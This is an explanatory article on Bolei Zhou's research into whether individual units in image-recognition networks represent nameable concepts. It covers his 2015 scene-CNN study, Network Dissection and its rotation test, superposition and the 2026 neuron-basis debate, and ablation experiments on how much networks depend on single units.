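# Bolei Zhou's views on what individual units reveal about neural networks

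## The question Zhou asks, and the 2015 study that raised it

Bolei Zhou is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who works on computer vision and on making neural networks easier to understand. A network that recognises images contains thousands of small components called units, and nobody specifies what any of them should respond to. Since 2015 Zhou and his co-authors have argued that many units nevertheless come to represent things people have words for, such as beds, lamps and trees, and that identifying what those units represent is a good way to start understanding the network. Critics dispute how closely the units match the words, and some doubt that single units are the right thing to study.

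Zhou earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018 under Antonio Torralba, taught at the Chinese University of Hong Kong until the end of 2021 and then moved to UCLA, where he is now an associate professor, according to UCLA Samueli's profile *Bolei Zhou*. Most of his claims about units appear in joint papers, but he gives his own views in his thesis and in talks, including one on the importance of individual units at a 2018 interpretability tutorial at CVPR, a large computer vision conference.

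### What a unit is

Some neural networks are trained to name the kind of place a photograph shows, such as a bedroom, a kitchen or a coast. The first layer of such a network slides small filters across the photograph's grid of pixels. At each position, each filter produces one number, which is high when the patch of pixels resembles the filter's pattern. Each filter is a unit, and the grid of numbers it produces for one photograph is its activation map, which shows where the unit responds and how strongly.

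The second layer does the same thing to the first layer's activation maps, so its units can respond to combinations of simpler patterns, and each later layer builds on the one before it in the same way. This kind of network is called a convolutional neural network, or CNN. In AlexNet, the 2012 design that matters most here, the first layer has 96 units with maps of 55 by 55 numbers. The fifth layer is followed by a "pooling" step, which shrinks each map by keeping only the highest number in each neighbourhood. The resulting stage, which researchers call pool5, has 256 units with maps of 6 by 6. A few more layers, whose units each give a single number for the whole picture, turn these maps into a score for every scene name.

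Training begins with random filters. An algorithm compares the network's scores with the correct label, slightly adjusts every filter to reduce the error, and repeats this over millions of photographs. People supply the photographs and the labels, but they don't supply a filter for beds.

A layer's representation of the photograph is the full set of its units' activations. With two units, the representation would be a point on a plane, with one axis per unit. With 256 units, it is a point in a 256-dimensional space, which can't be drawn but follows the same geometry. A direction in this space is a weighted mix of units, such as a lot of one and a little of another, and a single unit is the direction along one axis.

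### Units or the whole space?

In his thesis, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2018), Zhou reasons that a network that recognises images as well as people do has probably learned to separate the "underlying explanatory factors" in what it sees. His central question is what those factors are when a network learns to recognise objects or scenes, and whether they mean anything to people. The representation is "disentangled" if separate units stand for separate factors, such as one for beds and another for lamps. Training doesn't require this, since information about beds could be spread over forty units as long as later layers could recombine it.

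Shortly before Zhou's first study of units, the evidence seemed to favour spreading. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, began with the usual way of interpreting a unit, which is to collect the pictures that activate it most and look for what they have in common. If φ(x) is the representation of a picture x, and e is the direction along one unit's axis, this method searches a set of pictures for those with the largest ⟨φ(x), e⟩, which is the unit's activation. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e with a random direction v and ran the same search.

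The random directions looked just as meaningful. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top pictures for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and the top pictures for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Photographs run through AlexNet gave the same impression. The team concluded that meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, and that the individual axes are not special. The evidence was limited, because they judged the rows of pictures by eye and did not score how coherent each row was. Still, Zhou and three co-authors called the team's view the "default assumption" when they returned to the matter in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017).

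### One architecture, two training sets

Zhou's work on this question began with *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), presented at a conference in 2015. The study compared two networks with the same AlexNet architecture. One was trained on ImageNet, 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 object categories. The other was trained on Places, 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, with no object labels. The ImageNet network chose the right category 57.4% of the time, and the Places network 50.0%.

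Why scenes? The authors' reasoning is that a network trained on objects would be hard to read even if its units were orderly. One would expect the parts of a face to be eyes, nose and mouth, but those are the parts people happen to name, and a network could carve up faces in many other ways and recognise them equally well. Scenes are easier. The parts of a bedroom are a bed, a lamp, a side table, and they can stand almost anywhere in the room. If a scene network breaks its problem into parts, an observer has a fair chance of recognising them. (The same choice limits how far the result travels, since plenty of tasks have no parts with everyday names.)

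Before turning to units, Zhou and his coauthors tested which parts of a picture the scene network needs. They used scene photographs from the SUN database, in which people had outlined and named the objects. They deleted the outlined objects from each picture one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least reduced the score for the correct scene, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. The objects that remained were roughly the minimum the network needed to recognize the scene. In bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. The bookcase remained in 96% of bookstores, and the paintings in 81% of art galleries.

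Zhou and his colleagues next measured each unit's receptive field, the region of the picture that affects its activation. The architecture sets an upper limit on this region, but a unit may use much less. From a pool of 200,000 pictures, half scenes and half objects, they picked those that activated a given unit most. They made about 5,000 copies of each picture, covered a different spot in each copy with an 11-by-11-pixel patch, and recorded how much the activation changed. A large change meant that the covered spot mattered. They then aligned the maps of these changes and averaged them to get the unit's actual receptive field. In pool5 of the scene network, it was about 72 pixels across, though the architecture allowed 195. They could therefore crop each picture to the part that activated the unit, which made the next step much easier for the people doing it.

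Those people were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where anyone can do small tasks for pay. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 cut-down pictures with the strongest activations. The worker named what they had in common, in any words, and marked the pictures that did not fit. The worker then placed the name in one of six groups, which ran from simple elements and colours through textures, surfaces and object parts to whole objects and scenes. Each task also included three pictures that the unit responded to very weakly, and workers could not submit the task unless they rejected them.

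A unit's precision is the share of its pictures that fit its label. In pool5, a unit labelled "legs" reached 96% and one labelled "lamps" 84%, while "pool table" got 70% and "shrubs" only 54%. Zhou and his colleagues set a threshold of 75%, which around 60% of the units in each layer met. In both networks, the early layers held mostly units for colours and simple shapes, with units for objects and scenes appearing in later layers. The scene network had more units for whole objects than the network trained on object labels.

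### How many object units, and why those objects

It is unclear exactly how many more object units the Places network has than the ImageNet network. In the slides of a later talk, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou gave 151 object units out of 256 in pool5 for Places and 59 for ImageNet. But in the 2015 paper he and his colleagues counted 115 pool5 units in the Places network that do not detect objects, which leaves 141, and Zhou repeated the 115 in his thesis. Neither the paper nor the slides explain the difference of ten. It matters little to the argument, since 141 is 55% of the layer, 151 is 59%, and ImageNet's 59 units are 23%. The definition of "object" is a bigger source of uncertainty, because the paper's tally of object classes includes grass and road, which the instructions to the workers gave as examples of surfaces.

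Many objects had several units that responded to them. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people at different scales or doing different things, and six to lamps, each to a different type. In the ImageNet network, 15 units responded to dogs, which is less surprising because ImageNet has many dog categories.

Zhou and his colleagues considered two explanations for why units came to detect these objects and not others. One was that units form for the objects that appear most often. Across object classes, the correlation between how common an object is in SUN and how many pool5 units respond to it was 0.54. The other was that units form for objects that help tell scenes apart. To test this, they measured how well each object class alone would classify scenes, and counted the scene categories for which it was the most informative object. The correlation between that count and the number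 of units was 0.84.

This is the core of the inference Zhou has built on since. Objects make up scenes, so a network trained only on scene names benefits from detecting objects, especially those that distinguish one scene from another. Torralba said in MIT News' *Object recognition for free* (2015) that to know something is a bedroom, you need to see the bed. The 0.84 correlation is the best evidence for this because it accounts for which objects get units, beyond showing that some units match some objects. However, it is only a correlation, measured in one layer of one network.

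In his thesis Zhou goes further, writing that the network learns to disentangle meaningful factors "to solve the task it is being trained for". The 2015 data do not fully support this. The deletion experiment showed that the network's answer depends on the bed in the picture. It did not test whether the answer depends on the unit that responds to beds, which would require interfering with that unit. In the joint paper, Zhou and his coauthors were more careful, writing that they could not rule out other kinds of representation working alongside the objects. Torralba told MIT News that the units that matched no object might detect objects badly, detect pieces nobody has a name for, or reflect a network that had not finished learning.

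### What sixty pictures leave out

The 60 pictures that activate a unit most are a small and extreme sample of what it responds to. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked at the rest. They applied a version of the precision measure to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet's own labels in place of crowd workers, and found a unit that scored 98% because 59 of its top 60 pictures showed monarch butterflies. By the 2015 standard, this unit is a butterfly detector. But the full set held 1,241 monarchs, whose activations ran from the top of the range down to zero, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the pictures above it showed something other than a monarch.

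That last figure partly reflects how rare monarchs were. They made up only about one in 580 of the pictures, so even a unit that responds wrongly to a few per cent of the others will respond mostly to things that aren't monarchs. The unit also stayed at zero for more than four-fifths of all pictures but for only 6% of monarchs, so it clearly carries information about them. But it doesn't detect them in the ordinary sense of the word. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things, and they concede that what counts as a "detector" is partly a question of terminology.

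Their example comes from a layer that the 2015 workers never labelled, but figures in the 2015 paper also suggest that a unit can respond most strongly to the object it is named after and still miss most examples of it. Zhou and colleagues also tested pool5 units on the objects outlined in SUN, using average precision, a score that is high only if a unit finds most examples of an object with few false alarms. They called the performance of many units very high. Of the eight objects whose scores they gave as examples, bed reached 81%, none of the others reached 50%, and wardrobe scored 13%.

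Hand labelling also depends on having words for what a unit detects. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who was not an author, told MIT News that the visual world is much richer than our vocabulary for it. He found it exciting that a network might pick up visual elements that nobody could have labelled. This is a problem for hand labelling, because a unit that responds reliably to something without a name looks to a worker much like one that responds to nothing in particular.

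The study also did not answer Szegedy and colleagues' objection. The workers saw top pictures for units but not for random directions, so nobody knows how often they would have found a theme in those too. Zhou, Bau and colleagues took the objection seriously enough to quote it in the slides for their talk *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, under the heading "Are the emerging concepts real?"

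To answer that by hand, workers would have had to label a new set of directions for every comparison, and labelling the units alone was already slow. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, but by 2016 the leading networks had more than a hundred, and Zhou wrote in his thesis that human evaluation could not keep up with such deep networks. His team solved this with Network Dissection, which replaced the workers with a large set of pictures that people had already labelled.

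## Measuring units against named concepts, and the test by rotation

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the workers with pictures from Broden, a collection they assembled from five older ones. People had already outlined and named what most of the pictures show, down to the pixel. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, including 584 objects as well as scenes, object parts, textures, materials and colours. The method treats each unit as if it were designed to outline a concept, scores it against every concept, and finds the best match.

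### Scoring a unit

Every Broden picture goes through the network, which produces an activation map for each unit. For each unit k, the team finds the activation T_k that only 0.5% of positions exceed, counting every position in every picture. The maps are much coarser than the pictures, so the team enlarges each map to the size of the labelled picture, filling in the values between the original points ("upsampling"), and keeps only the pixels that reach T_k. What remains is a mask, M_k(x), which marks where unit k responds unusually strongly in picture x. If L_c(x) is the area that people labelled as concept c, the unit's score for that concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

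IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The numerator adds up the pixels that the mask and the label share, and the denominator adds up those that either covers. Suppose the concept is lamps and there are only three pictures. In the first, a lamp covers 10 pixels and the mask covers 8, 6 of them on the lamp, so together they cover 12. In the second, a lamp covers 10 pixels and the unit does not respond. The third has no lamp, but the mask covers 3 pixels. The shared area is 6 and the total is 12 + 10 + 3 = 25, so the IoU is 0.24. The missed lamp and the false alarm both lower the score, whereas the 2015 workers had no way to count misses.

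Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it by sharing about 8% of their area. It is still well above chance, because a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels and lands at random would average an IoU of at most about 0.005. If a unit passes for several concepts, the team keeps the one with the highest score. A layer's overall score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches, so six lamp detectors count once.

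To test whether people would accept the automatic labels, the team again used Mechanical Turk, this time with AlexNet trained on Places. Raters had found 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer interpretable. For each of these units, other raters saw a phrase and 15 pictures with the most active region highlighted, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the regions. They didn't know whether a person or the program had supplied the phrase. They accepted 91% of the human labels and 71% of the automatic ones. They accepted automatic labels more often for object units (75%) than for texture units (39%), and accepted only 37% of those in the network's first layer. Some mismatched human and automatic labels describe the same thing, as when the program chose "crosswalk" for a unit that people had called "horizontal lines".

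In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer version of the study, Zhou and his three co-authors list the method's limits. It cannot identify a unit whose concept is missing from Broden, such as the corner of a room. A unit for something narrower than any label, like the leg of a wooden stool, overlaps too little with "chair" to count. The method scores units one at a time, so it misses groups of units that jointly represent one concept. The enlarged maps can be a few pixels out of place. The number of unique detectors may favour large networks. Apart from the last, these limits mostly make the method miss detectors that exist.

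The 0.5% cut-off is more awkward because it can change what a unit is called. One unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but when the team loosened the cut-off to include weaker activations, the best match for both was the colour brown. They think the strict cut-off reveals what each unit is specifically sensitive to. But one could equally describe the horse unit as a unit for brown things that responds most strongly to horses. Gale and colleagues' monarch unit raised the same problem.

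### What changes with the training task

Automatic scoring allowed the team to compare many networks, usually by their last convolutional layer. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, in line with the 2015 result. The team also tested twelve self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as adding colour to grey photographs, reassembling a picture from shuffled pieces, or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The network trained to predict sound had some detectors for people and cars, which make noise. A network that learned to write captions had many object detectors.

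Zhou and his colleagues infer that "emergent units represent concepts required to solve a primary task". One of their examples is that the colouring network had almost no colour detectors. This is weak support, because the network received only grey pictures and so had no colour to detect, even though its task requires colour more than any other does.

Zhou and his colleagues have better evidence from switching one network between tasks. When they continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept. Among the others, a unit for white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two more dog units came to detect horses and cows, which are common in scene categories such as pasture and corral. When they switched from Places to ImageNet, 135 units kept their concept and several of the rest became dog detectors. Old and new concepts often had similar colours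 or textures. So the task influences what units detect, but a unit's previous concept seems to limit what it detects next.

### Rotating the layer

Szegedy and colleagues had found random directions in a layer's space just as meaningful as units, so a high score for a unit doesn't show that the unit is special. If they were right, most directions correspond to some concept. Alternatively, such directions may be rare, with training lining them up with the units. Bau and colleagues tested these possibilities by rotating the axes of the space. If most directions are meaningful, the new axes should match about as many concepts as the old ones, though not necessarily the same ones. If the units are special, the new axes should match fewer.

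Two units are enough to see how a rotation works. Let a be the activation of a lamp unit and b the activation of a bed unit. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

r₁ = (a + b)/√2 and r₂ = (b − a)/√2

A picture with only a lamp, where a = 10 and b = 0, gives r₁ = 7.1 and r₂ = −7.1. A picture with only a bed gives 7.1 and 7.1, and a picture with both gives 14.1 and 0. The new unit r₁ responds equally to a lamp and a bed. The new unit r₂ responds to a bed alone but not to a bed with a lamp beside it, so it would fail to respond to many bedrooms. The rotation loses no information, because a = (r₁ − r₂)/√2 and b = (r₁ + r₂)/√2 recover the original numbers exactly. In a layer of 256 units, a random rotation makes every new unit a mixture of all 256.

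The team took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, multiplied its output f(x) by a random rotation Q, and ran Network Dissection on the result. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. They also tried partial rotations and found that the number fell further as the rotation grew. They later repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on a newer version of Places and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

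Rotating a layer need not reduce the network's accuracy. If f(x) is the layer's output, Q is the rotation and g is the layers that follow, the original network computes g(f(x)). A network that first undoes the rotation, by computing g(QᵀQf(x)), gives identical answers. Zhou and his co-authors also checked that a network could learn from the rotated layer directly. They took a Places network with 50.3% accuracy, froze everything up to pool5, reset the later layers and retrained them. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original representation and 51.7% with the rotated one.

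Zhou and his colleagues concluded that interpretability and accuracy are separate properties that must be measured separately. The experiment supports this well, since its two networks perform almost equally but differ greatly in how many units match a concept. A representation can therefore hold just as much information without being disentangled in Zhou's sense. Still, across the networks the team tested, those with more object detectors also tended to provide better features for classifying other image datasets. But the networks trained on human labels formed one cluster and the self-supervised ones another, so much of that correlation may come from the difference between the two groups.

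The rotated units also suggest why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. A direction's top pictures can look coherent even when the direction is a poor detector. One rotated unit matched heads, and its top pictures looked highly consistent, but its IoU over all of Broden was lower than that of the original network's head unit.

### Random directions are weak competition

The rotation experiment shows that units match concepts better than random directions do, but not that they match better than the best possible directions. For example, a direction combining five units might match "bed" better than any of those units does alone. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a concept "will often align with a combination of a several hidden units" and wrote that they were measuring something narrower. In *Net2Vec* (2018), Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi fitted such combinations to Broden's concepts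 and found that most concepts needed several units and that one unit often helped with several concepts.

The theory of superposition gives a reason to expect this. A 256-dimensional space can hold only 256 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore represent more features than it has units by giving each feature one of these directions, with some interference between features. Each unit would then help represent several unrelated features. The standard example is a unit in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

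Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took this view of language models, whose units researchers usually call neurons. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. One of the researchers then rated 162 neurons and learned directions, and found the directions much more interpretable. In another language-model comparison, *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, learned directions beat both neurons and random directions. They kept a significant lead even without the learned cut-off that removes their weak activations.

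The most direct comparison of units and learned directions in image networks comes from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They took 80 units from each of two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and paired each unit with a learned direction from the same layer. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that didn't. They then picked which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

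An early version of the task was too easy because participants could choose a picture by the kind of thing it showed. If all the weak pictures showed monkeys, for example, they could choose the picture without a monkey. The researchers therefore matched the kinds of things shown on the two sides. Participants then scored 85.1% with learned directions and 76.2% with units in ResNet50, and 81.5% and 77.1% in VGG16. Scores for learned directions rose in deeper layers, where Zhou's object detectors are, while scores for units showed no clear rise.

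So learned directions did better than units, but the units also did much better than chance. The study tested only directions derived from the 300 pictures that most activated each direction's paired unit, not directions learned from a layer's activations as a whole. The researchers also say that matching the pictures only partly removed the shortcut. And because they used only the pictures that activated a unit or direction most and least, the scores don't show how many examples that unit or direction misses, which IoU does take into account.

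Learned directions need controls as well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders get similar interpretability scores on language models with random weights and on trained ones. A high average score therefore doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Szegedy and colleagues had made much the same objection to units.

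### Whether larger networks have clearer units

Zhou and his co-authors ranked ResNet first by number of unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and suggested that deeper designs are more interpretable. But VGG came first when they divided by the number of units in the layer. They acknowledged that the ranking partly reflects how many units each network has.

Roland Zimmermann and co-authors (2023) measured interpretability by testing people rather than counting labels, using an earlier form of the picture-choosing task. According to Colin and colleagues, Zimmermann's team compared a range of image networks and concluded that greater scale does not make units more interpretable. This doesn't contradict Network Dissection's count, since a larger network can contain more detectors without its typical unit being easier to interpret. In an automated follow-up in 2024,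 Zimmermann's team found that most networks have many interpretable units and differ mainly in how many very uninterpretable ones they have.

Comparisons based only on units may also be unfair to some networks. In Colin and colleagues' study, ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally interpretable when judged by their units, but ResNet50 was more interpretable when judged by learned directions. Its learned directions were also spread over more units, which fits the idea that it relies more on superposition. Network Dissection's rankings could have the same problem, because a network that spreads its concepts over several units gets less credit for them.

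### The return to neurons in 2026

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with sparse autoencoders. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find the evidence for superposition in image networks and now thinks he misread it.

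That evidence came from InceptionV1, which Zhou and his co-authors had dissected under the name GoogLeNet. Cammarata blames its messy late layers on problems with the architecture. After he changed the design but not the size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. Small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata explains the cat-and-car neuron by a V shape that cats and cars share. Zhou and his co-authors had noticed similar units in GoogLeNet, including one that responded to jets and white ellipsoids, and had called them generalisations of a concept.

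For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, a case similar to the earlier brown horse example.

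Other work avoids some of this difficulty by looking at how a neuron affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) took this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of an Anthropic research programme. One neuron they describe is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the writer of the Gospel of John. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". Network Dissection could not have detected this pattern because it considers only what activates a unit. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which fits the warning from Zhou and his co-authors about groups of units that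 share a concept.

Cammarata and four Goodfire colleagues followed with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Their model routes each token, or piece of text, to a few of its many blocks of neurons, known as experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role or one dominant role, though the team says some do have several unrelated ones.

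In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, a full account of what a large model does with one token would be very long. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group found that neurons looked selective largely because the routing had already sorted the tokens, but it has not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used.

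Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. She expects something like superposition in the channel that carries information from layer to layer, where the need to compress is greatest, but not in the neurons. Others are less impressed by the return to neurons. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

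## Removing units: how much a network depends on any one of them

A unit can respond to beds without helping the network recognise bedrooms, because later layers may give its output little weight. Knowing what activates a unit therefore doesn't show whether the network uses it. Ablation tests this more directly. Researchers set the unit's output to zero, leave everything else unchanged and measure how much worse the network performs.

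Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ran this test at the AI company DeepMind. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer network that sorts tiny photographs into the ten classes of a collection called CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each unit they calculated its class selectivity:

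selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 4 on its best class and 1 on the rest scores (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. The score is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

Removing the most selective units did not do the most damage, as it should have if those units did the important work. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, although this correlation came mostly from the early layers and the later ones showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

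Networks that depended heavily on single units also seemed to generalise worse. Networks that had to memorise randomly assigned labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, the five that did best on new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Morcos and his colleagues concluded that methods based on analysing highly selective units "may be misleading", and listed Zhou's 2015 study among the work that had drawn attention to such units.

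They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as beds or snow. The distinction matters because a unit's class selectivity also depends on how many classes contain the feature it detects. A perfect tree detector in a network with 365 scene classes might have an average activation of 4 in every class that has trees and 0 in every other. Its class selectivity would be 0.95 if 10 classes had trees and 0.57 if 100 did, though it would detect trees equally well in both cases.

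### Overall accuracy and the accuracy of one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the result but argued that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. They removed units one at a time from AlexNet and the newer ResNet18, and measured the accuracy of each class separately. One unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Without it, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

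These figures are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes of equal size, so a network could become useless at recognising one kind of room with little change in its average score. Losing 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points, and the loss on bedrooms lowers it by another 0.04. Together, these two classes account for about half of the overall loss of 0.2 points.

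Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also hurt accuracy on fountains and hot springs. In an ImageNet network, a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background mattered for recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

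Removing selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less than removing other units, as Morcos and his colleagues would have predicted, but it did more damage to whichever class suffered most. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) also found that selective units are not critical to a network's general performance, using a measure of how independent a unit is of the others in its layer.

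Zhou's team also removed units in groups. For each class, they first removed the unit whose loss lowered accuracy on that class most, then the next most important, and so on. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. Since average class accuracy starts at about 50%, losing the ten most important of the layer's 256 units removes most of the network's ability to recognise a given type of scene.

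### Whether chance explains the largest drops

The largest drop in accuracy over 365 classes will be sizeable for almost any unit, even one unrelated to any particular class. Zhou and his co-authors had 200 test pictures for each Places class. Suppose that removing a unit changes whether the network is right on 5% of the pictures, at random and equally often in each direction. In a typical class, 10 pictures change, and the net gain or loss is usually around 3 pictures, or 1.6 points. But the largest loss among the 365 classes would be about 5 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 pictures per class, the same assumption gives about 10 points. A 10-point drop is therefore fairly weak evidence that a unit matters to a class, although a drop of 23 or 50 points is far larger than these random changes would produce.

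As a control in the ablation study, the team rotated the layer, as they had for Network Dissection, and removed random directions instead of units. They again took the worst-hit class on the same pictures, so chance should inflate both sets of figures. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing units still damaged the worst-hit class more than removing random directions did.

So the effect doesn't come entirely from picking the worst class, but it is harder to tell how much of any one drop is real. Removing a unit also lowered overall accuracy slightly more than removing a random direction did, so it may simply have changed more answers. Random directions are also a weak baseline, as they were in the earlier experiment.

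Which classes are damaged is better evidence. If the damage were due to chance, it wouldn't fall on bedrooms and youth hostels in particular when the bed unit is removed. The gains would also be about as large as the losses, but Zhou and colleagues describe the gains as slight and found no meaningful pattern in the classes that improved.

Removing units in groups raises a similar problem, because the method picks units for the damage they do, while the comparison removes units at random. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, which Zhou co-wrote, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by ranking the units on training pictures and measuring the damage on new ones. They used VGG-16, a larger network with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they measured how well the network told it apart from all the others, giving the class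 and the rest equal weight, so that guessing scores 50%.

The four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them cut the ski-resort score from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 units cut it to 53.5%, little better than guessing, but lowered accuracy over all scenes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the team instead kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, the ski-resort score fell only to 77.7%, while accuracy over all scenes fell to 2.1%.

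The same thing happened across the 365 classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its score to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. This is the best evidence in the debate that a network's ability to recognise a scene depends on a small part of a layer. But it concerns groups of 20 units, and the team chose those units for the damage their removal did, not for matching a concept.

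### Whether it helps to know what a unit detects

Zhou's larger claim is that knowing what a unit detects helps explain what the network uses it for. In the 2018 paper, he and his co-authors tested this by trying to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when a unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three copies of AlexNet and tested it on the units of two more. The classifier was right for 38.67% of units when it used Network Dissection's concept scores and 38.08% when it used class selectivity.

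Both results are good with 365 classes to choose from. Zhou and colleagues write that concept alignment "outperforms" the other measures, but the two test networks have only 512 units between them in the layer they used, so the difference comes to three units. It is a tie. Even a tie is respectable for the concept scores, because selectivity comes directly from the unit's responses to the 365 classes, while the concept scores come from a separate collection of pictures. (They are less independent than this sounds, since about two-fifths of Broden's concepts are themselves types of scene.)

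Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a concept were the ones that mattered to many classes, while units that mattered to one class or none matched less well. This makes sense if the network recognizes scenes by the objects in them, because a snow detector can help with any snowy scene. The finding suggests that class selectivity is a poor way to look for the units Zhou cares about.

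### How training moves information between units

Training methods affect how much a network depends on single units, even when accuracy hardly changes. Batch normalisation, a common technique, speeds up training by keeping each unit's activations at a similar average and spread. Morcos and colleagues found that it lowers class selectivity and helps networks withstand ablation. Zhou's team likewise found that, with batch normalisation, removing a unit does less damage to the class it affects most.

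Batch normalisation also makes units harder to name. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an AlexNet with batch normalisation had clearly fewer concept detectors than the standard version, although it was slightly more accurate (50.5% against 50.0%). Zhou and his co-authors suspect, but did not test, that batch normalisation lets a network rotate its axes easily as it learns, which would have the same effect as their random rotations.

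Dropout, another common technique, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Its effect on concept detectors depends on which layers use it. The standard AlexNet uses dropout only in the fully connected layers near the output. When Zhou's team removed it, the last convolutional layer gained texture detectors but lost object detectors. When they added dropout to that convolutional layer, switching off half of its units at a time, the number of interpretable units fell sharply. Removing any one unit then did much less harm to the class it affected most. Accuracy fell by 2%, and units in the previous layer became more important to particular classes, which the team interprets as compensation.

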